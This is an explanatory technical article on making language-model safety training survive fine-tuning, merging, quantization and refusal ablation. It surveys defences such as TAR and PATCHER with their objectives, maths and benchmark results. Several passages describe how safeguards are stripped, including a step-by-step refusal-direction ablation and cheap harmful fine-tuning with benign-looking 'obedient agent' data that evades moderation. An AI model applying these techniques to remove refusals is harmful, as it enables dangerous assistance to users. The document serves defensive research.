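# Alignment training that anticipates later fine-tuning, merging and quantization

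## How aligned models are changed after training

Developers align a language model by training it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This alignment training comes after the initial training on large amounts of text. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning or preference optimisation, where it learns to produce answers that people or other models rate highly. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can then change them. Users fine-tune a model on new data, merge it with another model, round its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or edit it so that it stops refusing. Any change to the weights after alignment training is a downstream modification, and each kind can weaken the behaviour that the model learned in alignment training.

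Several methods prepare a model before release for later changes such as fine-tuning, merging and quantization. Some apply a simulated modification during training so that the model learns to keep its behaviour under it. Others make behaviour stable under small changes to the trained weights, or try to make harmful retraining fail. The hardest test for any of these methods is a held-out modification, one that the developer did not simulate.

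The problem is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company can patch or withdraw a model that it serves itself, as OpenAI did with an overly flattering update of GPT-4o in April 2025, but it cannot recall published weights, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When they wrote, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month. Even small models have many modified copies. A census of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four base models with one to two billion parameters. Some were fine-tuned for code or function calling, while others were trained on harmful data or deliberately edited to remove their refusals.

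### What alignment training leaves in the weights

Alignment training makes only small changes to a model's weights. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven released models and found a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more between the two sets of weights, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was only 0.20 to 0.60 for models that had gone through much longer further training on mathematics or code. The update, which is the difference between the two versions' weights, has a few strong directions and many weak ones. In a small Qwen model that Altaf fine-tuned on instructions, the strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries), compared with 0.6% in random noise. This pattern is not specific to alignment, since training on Wikipedia text produced much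 the same one, as did preference training with half of the labels swapped at random.

Reinforcement learning seems to change fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined released models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* and found that reinforcement learning and preference optimisation left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The number format may account for part of that gap. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits. When Altaf trained with weights in that format, rounding discarded so many small updates that 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. Training very few parameters can also be enough to produce refusals. The method in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace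 Adaptation* (2025) matched a heavier training pipeline on safety while updating 0.19% to 0.24% of the parameters.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) challenges the suggestion from such findings that safety might sit in a small part of the weights, which a developer could guard. In five Llama and Qwen models, the researchers extracted the main directions of the alignment update and confined later fine-tuning updates to them. Compared with random directions of equal energy, these directions made both maths training and harmful training more effective. The researchers then fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples and removed the alignment directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness and maths accuracy both fell. If safety has no separate linear subspace, a developer cannot protect it by freezing a few directions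 and has to account for changes anywhere in the weights.

### The kinds of modification

Full fine-tuning continues training on new data and may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper form that freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. This saving makes serious retraining affordable for individuals. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run with LoRA that substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about nine US dollars.

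Merging combines the weights of several models without further training. Many recipes use task vectors, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain. A task vector $\tau$ is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from, $\theta_0$. The merged model is then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i,$$

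where $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly each vector counts. The arithmetic shows how alignment can thin out. Take an aligned model $\theta_0 + \tau_a$ and a partner $\theta_0 + \tau_b$ that never had alignment training. Their plain average is $\theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_b$, which carries the alignment update at half strength. Had the partner started from the aligned model instead, the average would have kept $\tau_a$ whole.

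Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. In its simplest form, a weight $w$ becomes $s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$, where $s$ is the step between allowed values, so no weight within the format's range changes by more than $s/2$. With 4 bits, there are only 16 allowed values. Because alignment training changes most weights only slightly, a weight's values before and after that training can round to the same number. Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero, commonly the smallest ones, to save memory or computation.

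Refusal ablation removes the direction in a model's activations that is associated with refusing, and it requires no fine-tuning. To find the direction, a user runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts, averages the activations for each group, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to a unit vector $r$. The edit replaces every activation $x$ with $x - (x \cdot r)\,r$. A user can make it permanent by projecting $r$ out of each weight matrix that writes to those activations. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), 32 prompts of each kind were enough to find the direction. Removing this direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse. The models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were, for example, incomplete or beyond their abilities, so refusal as a whole has more than one component.

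### What a developer can know before release

Quantization is the most predictable of these changes. A handful of formats cover most use, the tools are public, and the result depends almost entirely on weights the developer already has, so the developer can quantize the model to each format and test it before release. Pruning and refusal ablation also follow published recipes and act on the developer's own weights, but the user chooses how much to prune, which prompts to use to find the refusal direction, and which layers to edit.

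Developers can partly predict which models users will merge with theirs. Merging works only if the models have similar weights, and Song and Zheng quantify this with a bound. For two trained models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the loss of their average exceeds the mean of their losses by at most $\tfrac{\beta}{8}\lVert\theta_1 - \theta_2\rVert^2$, where $\beta$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss. Users therefore normally merge models trained from the same pretrained model. A developer can collect or train plausible merge partners, but doesn't know which one a user will pick or in what proportion they will merge it.

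Fine-tuning by a stranger is the hardest change to foresee, because the developer doesn't know the data, the learning rate or the length of training. The data alone make a large difference. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, researchers aligned copies of Llama-2-7B with safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the later fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the copies with similar safety data had attack success rates as much as 10.33 percentage points higher. Choosing the more durable safety examples required access to the later data, which a company that runs a fine-tuning service has but a developer who publishes weights does not.

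### Accidental and deliberate damage

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for modified models, distinguishes accidental tampering, where someone adapts a model to a harmless task and erodes its safeguards as a side effect, from malicious tampering, where the loss of safeguards is the aim. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights while the model stays useful.

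In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that fine-tuning can accidentally make an aligned model less safe. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and gave the models 330 harmful instructions before and after. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers graded 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the models less safe.

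Later models show the same weakness to varying degrees. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models with LoRA for one pass over harmless data from up to five domains. Average refusal rates across seven safety benchmarks fell in 15 of the 16 resulting models. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
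|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little, but the spread in the code column is too wide to dismiss. Training on maths looks nearly harmless here, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and one of its two models was also Llama-3.1-8B. A dataset's subject is evidently a poor guide to how much harm it will do. The two studies also used different training recipes and scoring, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

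Deliberate attacks need little data. With ten harmful examples and less than 20 US cents, Qi and colleagues raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%. They also tried ten examples that contained nothing toxic and only taught the model that it was an absolutely obedient agent. These raised the rate to 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged them. So inspecting the training data does not reliably distinguish an attack from an accident. In practice, the difference is that a well-meaning user stops once the model does the new task well, while an attacker can try many settings and keep the most harmful result.

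### Where a defence can act

Hossain and colleagues sort defences by when they are applied. An alignment-stage defence changes the model before release. A fine-tuning-stage defence changes the later training, for instance by mixing in safety examples, and a post-tuning defence repairs the model afterwards. The last two need the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning. A company can require them in its own fine-tuning service, but nobody can make people who have downloaded the weights use them.

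Seth and colleagues argue that the person who fine-tuned a model is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage, since the damage exists only in that copy. This holds for accidental damage if someone checks for it, but relying on that person gives no protection when they are an attacker who wants the damage. The comparison by Seth and colleagues also includes Vaccine and TAR, two alignment-stage methods designed for use before release, but runs them in place of the user's own training procedure, so the scores do not measure protection built in beforehand.

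### The general objective

The alignment-stage methods that simulate modifications share one form. The developer looks for weights that stay safe, on average, after a range of modifications, and that remain useful:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{m \in S} L_{\text{safe}}\big(m(\theta)\big) \; + \; \lambda \, L_{\text{use}}(\theta)$$

The weights that the developer will release are $\theta$, and $S$ is the set of $|S|$ simulated modifications. Each $m$ in $S$ turns the released weights into modified weights $m(\theta)$. $S$ normally includes the case of no change, so that the model is also safe as released. $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety loss, which is high when a model answers harmful requests, and $L_{\text{use}}$ is the loss on ordinary tasks. The positive number $\lambda$ sets how much usefulness counts relative to safety.

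Training by gradient descent requires the derivative of $m(\theta)$ with respect to $\theta$, which is much easier to compute for some modifications than for others. Merging with a fixed partner is linear, so it only rescales the gradient. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so developers use a straight-through estimator, an approximation that treats the rounding step as if it passed the gradient through unchanged. Fine-tuning is a series of gradient steps, each of which multiplies the derivative by $I - \eta H$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ the learning rate and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The exact calculation requires more computation with every simulated step, which gives developers a strong reason to approximate it.

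The average in the formula can be low even when one modification in $S$ does great damage, and an attacker will look for that modification. Replacing the average with a maximum fixes this but makes training harder. The formula also has no term for held-out modifications, so safety under them depends on how far the learned behaviour generalises beyond $S$, which only testing can establish.

### What counts as success

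*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out four conditions that a model should meet to be defended against an attacker who trains it on harmful data with a limited budget.

Resistance is the central condition. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness $f$ and the highest acceptable value $\phi$. Strong resistance means that $f(\theta_t) \le \phi$ after any number $t$ of harmful training steps. Weak resistance means that the model eventually exceeds $\phi$, but only after more steps than the attacker has the resources to run. Strong resistance is probably out of reach for open weights. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so defenders can only increase the resources an attack requires.

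Stability requires the defended model to perform about as well on harmless tasks as the undefended one, and to be no easier to trick with adversarial prompts. Generalization requires resistance to harmful data that the defender did not use. In the weaker version, the attacker's examples come from the same domain as the defender's, and in the stronger version they come from a different one, such as harmful question answering when the defender trained against toxic text. Trainability requires that the defended model can still learn harmless new tasks in about as many steps as before. Rosati and colleagues call trainability optional, since a model that nobody can retrain is still protected, but they warn that without it honest users would have a reason to break the defence.

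They also recommend testing resistance with learning rates ranging from too low to teach anything to high enough to ruin the model, with many training passes, and with attacks designed by someone who knows the defence. The scheme covers only supervised fine-tuning. Merging, rounding and pruning have no steps to count, so resistance depends only on whether $f(m(\theta)) \le \phi$ for the modification $m$. Later work has kept the core of the definition. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) requires that harmful fine-tuning be hard while other fine-tuning stays easy, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds explicitly that the attacker controls the training settings.

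### Measures

Studies of these defences report a small number of scores.

| Measure | Definition | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful test requests that the model answers | Lower |
| Refusal rate | Share of harmful test requests that the model refuses | Higher |
| StrongREJECT score | Score from 0 to 1 for how fully and usefully the model answers harmful requests | Lower |
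| Forget quality | One minus accuracy on questions about knowledge that the model was meant to lose | Higher |
| Over-refusal rate | Share of harmless requests that the model refuses | Lower |
| Utility | Accuracy on ordinary tasks, such as the MMLU-Pro test of knowledge and reasoning | Higher |

Forget quality is a score for unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The other safety scores measure how readily a model answers harmful requests. They should be reported with a utility score, because a model too damaged to write a coherent sentence also gives no dangerous help. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack only if it lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

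Refusal rate and attack success rate often do not add up to 100%, because a response can be safe without containing a recognisable refusal. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a detector of explicit refusals and a safety classifier disagreed on roughly a tenth of 91,090 responses to harmful prompts. In 92% of those disagreements, the detector found no refusal but the classifier rated the response safe. Keyword matching adds a further error because fine-tuning changes how a model phrases its refusals. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses another language model as judge because keyword matching undercounts the refusals of fine-tuned models. Because of both errors, a fall in keyword-matched refusals can overstate how dangerous a modified model has become.

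The choice of test questions matters as much. One of Seth and colleagues' medical models refused 79.5% of requests on the HarmBench benchmark but only 22.1% on AdvBench. After they fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell slightly, from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that invited unfair lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of its answers that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

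## Simulating fine-tuning inside the training loop

In November 2022, Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models, whose starting weights make a harmful task hard to learn through later fine-tuning but leave other tasks easy to learn. Their algorithm simulated the harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusted the starting weights so that the simulated run would perform poorly. They tested the idea on a model based on BERT, a small language model that researchers mostly use to classify text. The model largely failed to learn to identify people's gender, but its ability to classify professions did not suffer.

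TAR, PATCHER and AntiDote apply the same structure to chat models. Each method modifies a copy of the model, measures how safe the copy is, and updates the original weights so that a copy modified this way would be safer. They differ mainly in how they modify the copy and which loss they use to measure its safety.

### Meta-learning and its first-order approximation

The underlying technique is meta-learning, which trains a model to be good at later learning. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the standard version, known as MAML. It has two nested loops. The inner loop copies the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tunes the copy on a sampled task for one or a few gradient steps. The outer loop measures the copy's loss on fresh data from that task and changes $\theta$ to reduce it. With one inner step at learning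 rate $\eta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L_i(\theta)\big),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on task $i$. MAML therefore looks for a starting point from which a few steps bring a large improvement.

A defence against harmful fine-tuning needs the opposite. Its inner loop is a simulated attack that lowers a harmful loss $L_{\text{harm}}$ over $K$ steps:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_0 = \theta.$$

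The outer loop lowers the safety loss of the attacked copy, $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_K)$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the starting weights contains the factor $I - \eta H$ from the general objective once for each attack step:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_K) = (I - \eta H_0)(I - \eta H_1)\cdots(I - \eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_K),$$

where $H_t$ is the second-derivative matrix of $L_{\text{harm}}$ at $\theta_t$. To apply all the factors, a developer has to store or recompute every intermediate copy of the model, which is impractical for billions of weights and dozens of steps.

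The first-order approximation leaves out every factor. It computes an ordinary gradient at the attacked copy, $\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_K)$, and applies it to the original weights. In image classification, Finn and colleagues found that this shortcut performed nearly as well as the full calculation and ran about a third faster. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) derives the conditions under which the error it introduces does not prevent convergence, and *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the bias as irreducible.

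The good result in image classification may not carry over to tamper resistance. MAML normally uses only a few inner steps, so the product of the missing factors is close to the identity matrix. A harmful fine-tuning run can last hundreds or thousands of steps, and each step adds another missing factor to the product.

### An example with two parameters

A very small model shows what the simulation can detect and what it depends on. Let the model have two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and let its output $uv$ measure how far it complies with a harmful request, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. An attacker trains it towards 1 with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - uv)^2$. One gradient step at rate $\eta$ changes the parameters to

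$$u + \eta(1 - uv)v \quad \text{and} \quad v + \eta(1 - uv)u.$$

The starting points $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0.1)$ both give an output of 0, so no test of the model's behaviour can distinguish them. Ordinary safety training cannot either, because if the safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(uv)^2$, the loss and its gradient are zero at both points.

The starting points $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0.1)$ respond very differently to an attack. When $u = 0$, a single step produces the output $\eta v^2$. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, that step raises the output to 0.1 from $(0, 1)$ but only to 0.001 from $(0, 0.1)$. At that rate, an attacker starting from $(0, 0.1)$ needs 20 steps to exceed 0.1.

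One simulated attack step from $(0, 1)$ leads to the attacked copy $(0.1, 1)$, where the safety loss is 0.005. The exact gradient with respect to the starting values of $u$ and $v$ is $(0.091, 0.02)$, so training lowers both parameters. Lowering $v$ makes the model slower to retrain. Lowering $u$ below zero only starts the model further from the attacker's target, and it moves the released model's output away from 0. The first-order gradient, $(0.1, 0.01)$, points in roughly the right direction, with a relative error of 14%, but its $v$ component, which makes retraining slower, is half the exact value.

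The protection at $(0, 0.1)$ also depends on the assumed learning rate. With a rate of 10, one step moves the parameters to $(1, 0.1)$ and raises the output from 0 to 0.1. From the unprotected start, one step at rate 0.1 leads to $(0.1, 1)$, which is the same point with $u$ and $v$ swapped. Since $u$ and $v$ play the same role, the attacker can then return to a rate of 0.1 and progress exactly as fast as if there had been no defence. Keeping the rate at 10 would fail, because the next step would send the output to about 17. Large learning rates can ruin real models too, but an attacker can search for a schedule that works.

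### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to modern chat models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using a method called tampering attack resistance (TAR). They assume an attacker who has full access to the weights but limited compute, such as enough for 500 fine-tuning steps. An attacker with a large share of the compute used for the original training could train a model without safeguards instead.

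They applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mainly to remove knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. For biosecurity, the procedure is as follows.

1. The developer installs an initial safeguard. Training pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous biology text towards fixed random vectors, with a different vector for each token, while an ordinary language-modelling loss preserves performance on other text.
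2. The developer samples an attack and runs it on a copy of the model. Each attack consists of 64 steps of full fine-tuning.
3. A tamper-resistance loss measures the safety of the attacked copy on hazardous text that the attack did not use.
4. A straight-through estimator passes the gradient back to the original weights. It treats the change that the attack made to the weights as a constant, which gives the same result as the first-order approximation.
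5. A retain loss preserves the usefulness of the unattacked model. It combines the language-modelling loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's current activations and those it had before tamper-resistance training.
6. The developer adds the two gradients, with a weight of 4 for tamper resistance and 1 for usefulness, and updates the original weights.

Steps 2 to 6 make up one outer step, and TAR performs 750 outer steps. There are six simulated attacks, one for each combination of two learning rates ($2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $4 \times 10^{-5}$) and three choices of data. Two of the data choices are different collections of biology text. The third starts with harmless text and switches to hazardous biology partway through. Tamirisa and colleagues added this mixed attack after a similar one broke an earlier version of the defence. All six attacks use the same optimiser,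 the same batch size and full fine-tuning.

TAR computes the tamper-resistance loss at intervals during each simulated attack, for example after every fourth step of a 64-step run of harmful training, and averages the gradients. The model therefore trains against short attacks as well as long ones, without a separate run for each length. The intermediate models are not independent samples, because they all come from training on the same data in the same order.

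The initial safeguard and the training loop have different effects. The table shows forget quality on biosecurity questions, both before any attack and averaged over 26 test attacks. Random guessing would score 75%.

| Version of the model | Before attack | After attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 72.7% | 38.4% |
| Training loop only | 52.7% | 64.5% |
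| Full TAR | 71.9% | 64.8% |

With the initial safeguard alone, the model appears to have lost the hazardous knowledge, but fine-tuning recovers most of it. The training loop alone provides almost all of the durability but leaves much more of the hazardous knowledge in the released model, because TAR computes the tamper-resistance loss only on attacked copies. The general formula avoids this by including the unmodified model among the simulated modifications, whereas TAR relies on the initial safeguard.

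### Blocking the attacker for the whole run

The choice of loss for the attacked copy turned out to matter a great deal. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful text minimises the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the model assigns to the token $y$ that actually comes next in that text. The obvious defence is to maximise this loss, as Henderson and colleagues did.

When Tamirisa and colleagues tried maximising the attacker's cross-entropy loss, it rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated run and then fell quickly, so the attack still succeeded a little later. Maximising cross-entropy can also make training diverge, because it has no upper limit.

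Averaging over the run helps explain the failure. Suppose the defender measures the attacker's loss at 16 points. A loss of 8 at every point gives an average of 8, but so does a loss of 98 at the first point and 2 at the other 15. In the second case, the attacker has nearly succeeded by the second measurement. Averaging cannot be the full explanation, because the comparison used a version that capped the loss and the attacker still recovered.

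TAR instead maximises the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, summed over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, and reaches its maximum, $\log V$, when every token has probability $1/V$. The attacker's cross-entropy is then also $\log V$, whatever the harmful text contains. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so $\log V$ is about 11.8.

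Because entropy has a maximum, an extreme value early in the run cannot make up for low values later. High cross-entropy is also a weaker condition than high entropy. It requires only that the model give the correct token a low probability, so a confidently wrong prediction satisfies it, while high entropy rules out all confident predictions. By the end of TAR's training, the attacker made no progress throughout the 64-step run. In one later attack, entropy stayed close to its maximum for about the first 200 steps.

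A model with maximum entropy produces noise, which is acceptable when the aim is to withhold knowledge but not when the aim is a coherent refusal. For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues use the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. For a harmful request $x$, a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$, the loss on the attacked copy is

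$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the attacked copy assigns to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the answer's probability under the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss is low when the attacked copy still favours the refusal more strongly than the original model did.

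This version simulates 64-step attacks that train on harmful answers at three learning rates, and it runs for only 100 outer steps. By the end of training, the attacked copies almost always preferred refusals throughout the simulated attacks. The benefit was much smaller against attacks that used other harmful data, where the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the original model.

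The length of the simulated attack matters too. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each version for 1,000 steps. The longer the simulated attack, the higher the attacker's loss stayed and the longer it took to fall. Ordinary meta-learning aims for success after as few steps as possible, but a defender benefits from simulating as many as the available compute allows. TAR needs a lot of compute because it runs a new attack for every update, so 750 updates with 64-step attacks require 48,000 attack steps.

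### PATCHER and reusable attack vectors

In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* introduced PATCHER, which alternates between two stages and makes longer attacks computationally feasible by using each one many times.

In the attack stage, PATCHER copies the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps. The task vector of this harmful fine-tuning is the attack vector $\delta$. In the defence stage, PATCHER trains the original model for up to 1,000 steps on harmful requests paired with safe answers. The loss is

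$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the cross-entropy on the safe answers. The interpolation factor $\alpha$, normally 0.5, divides the weight between the model with the attack vector added and the model as released. PATCHER then computes a new attack from the updated weights and repeats the cycle 15 times.

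Because $\delta$ stays fixed during the defence stage, the gradient of $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta)$ is an ordinary gradient at the attacked weights. TAR uses the same first-order approximation. Unlike TAR, PATCHER keeps the same $\delta$ as $\theta$ changes. Its 15 cycles contain 15,000 defence steps but only 4,500 attack steps. Running a fresh 300-step attack for every defence step would take 4.5 million attack steps.

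PATCHER also needs no separate initial safeguard, because the term $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$ trains the released model to refuse. However, its loss has no term for usefulness. The loss corresponds to the general formula with two simulated modifications, the attack vector and no change, and with $\lambda$ set to zero.

A parallel version runs the two stages at the same time on separate processors, so the defender works with an attack on a slightly older model. It defines $\delta$ as the difference between the old attacked copy and the current weights, so adding $\delta$ applies the attack but also undoes the defender's recent progress. The parallel version saves time and did almost as well on the AdvBench test prompts, with an attack success rate of 19.0%, compared with 18.2% when the stages run in sequence. The gap was larger on BeaverTails, another set of harmful prompts, where the rates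 were 26.1% and 18.1%.

### The argument for longer and reused attacks

Two propositions about the relative gradient error $\rho$ support the design. This error is the distance between the defender's estimated gradient and the true gradient for the attacker's run, divided by the size of the true gradient. If $\rho$ is below 1, a small enough step in the estimated direction still makes the attacked model safer.

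The first proposition covers attacks of different lengths. Suppose the defender simulates $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and the attacker later runs $T_{\text{test}}$ steps, which is at least as many. For a small learning rate,

$$\rho \le \eta\left[M_h T_{\text{test}} + M_s G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\right] + O(\eta^2).$$

$M_h$ and $M_s$ are upper bounds on the curvature of the harmful loss and the safe loss. $G$ is the largest ratio between the sizes of their gradients in the part of the attack that the defender did not simulate.

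The term with $M_h$ comes from the factors $I - \eta H_t$ that the first-order approximation drops. There is one factor for every step of the attack, and each differs from the identity by at most $\eta M_h$. The other term comes from stopping the simulation early. Each step that the defender leaves out would move the weights further and change the safe gradient by a relative amount of at most about $\eta M_s G$. Simulating a longer attack shrinks this second term and can remove it, but a first-order defence still has the error from the dropped factors.

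The second proposition covers reuse. It assumes that both attacks last $T$ steps and that the defender has already taken $k$ steps with the same attack vector. The error is then at most

$$B_\eta + \eta^2 M_h M_s T k + O(\eta^3),$$

where $B_\eta$ is roughly $\eta M_h T$ and does not depend on $k$. The reasoning is that $k$ defence steps move the starting weights by an amount proportional to $\eta k$, and an attack from the new starting point differs from the old one by about $\eta M_h T$ times that movement. Reuse therefore enters only through $\eta^2$. Relative to $B_\eta$, its contribution is $\eta M_s k$, so an old attack vector is nearly as good as a new one as long as $k$ is small compared with $1/(\eta M_s)$.

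These results explain why both choices might work, but they don't predict how well. They assume plain gradient descent and a defender who knows the attacker's data and learning rate. But the experiments use the AdamW optimiser, which scales each weight's step separately, and the attack data differ between training and testing. The bounds also limit only the error in a single gradient, so they don't guarantee that the final model will refuse.

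### PATCHER on the kind of attack it simulates

The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model trained to follow instructions but not previously trained for safety. During training, PATCHER simulated attacks using harmful answers from BeaverTails. The test attack fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 other BeaverTails examples and 800 school maths problems. The comparison model received ordinary safety training on the same safe answers as PATCHER, also for 15,000 steps.

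After the attack, PATCHER's attack success rate on AdvBench was 18.2%, compared with 56.0% for ordinary safety training. On two other sets of harmful requests, PATCHER lowered the rate from 38.8% to 18.1% (BeaverTails) and from 58.6% to 26.5% (HEx-PHI). For a larger model, Llama3-8B, it lowered the AdvBench rate by a similar amount, from 90.7% to 56.4%, but the attacked model still answered more than half of the requests. PATCHER worked better against small attack datasets than large ones.

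The size of the improvement depends heavily on which model judges the answers. The figures above come from Qwen3-Max, a language model that scores each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a successful attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* repeats the scoring with four other models. The table gives the average attack success rate over the three sets of prompts.

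| Judge | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 20.9% | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 16.9% | 4.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 15.7% | 5.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 10.2% | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 11.5% | 4.0 |

PATCHER does better under every judge, which is good evidence that it helps, but the size of the benefit is not well supported. The reduction shrinks from 30 percentage points to between 3 and 6 when the judge changes. There is some reason to trust Qwen3-Max. A computer science student labelled 650 answers by hand and marked 137 as harmful, while the judge marked 139, and 108 answers were marked by both. The gap also stays large when scores of 4 count as successful attacks, with averages of 63.8% and 36.7%. However, the published agreement figures are not broken down by defence, so they cannot rule out that the judge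 treats the two models' answers differently.

In the same experiments, TAR had an attack success rate of 91.2% on AdvBench, far worse than ordinary safety training. This is weak evidence about TAR because the test version was trained for 250 updates, compared with 15,000 defence steps for PATCHER, and used batches of 4 examples instead of the original 64. It also set the weight on tamper resistance to 4, compared with 0.1 in the original refusal version.

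### What makes PATCHER work

The PATCHER paper varies the main settings one at a time. The defence was weak with simulated attacks of 50 steps. It improved rapidly as they were lengthened to 300 steps, as the first proposition would suggest, and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the training and test attacks diverge because they use different data. A longer simulation would then approximate the training attack more closely, but not the test attack.

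Reusing an attack vector had a larger effect than the second proposition might suggest.

| Defence steps per attack vector | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8% | 13.9% | 16.6% |
| 500 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

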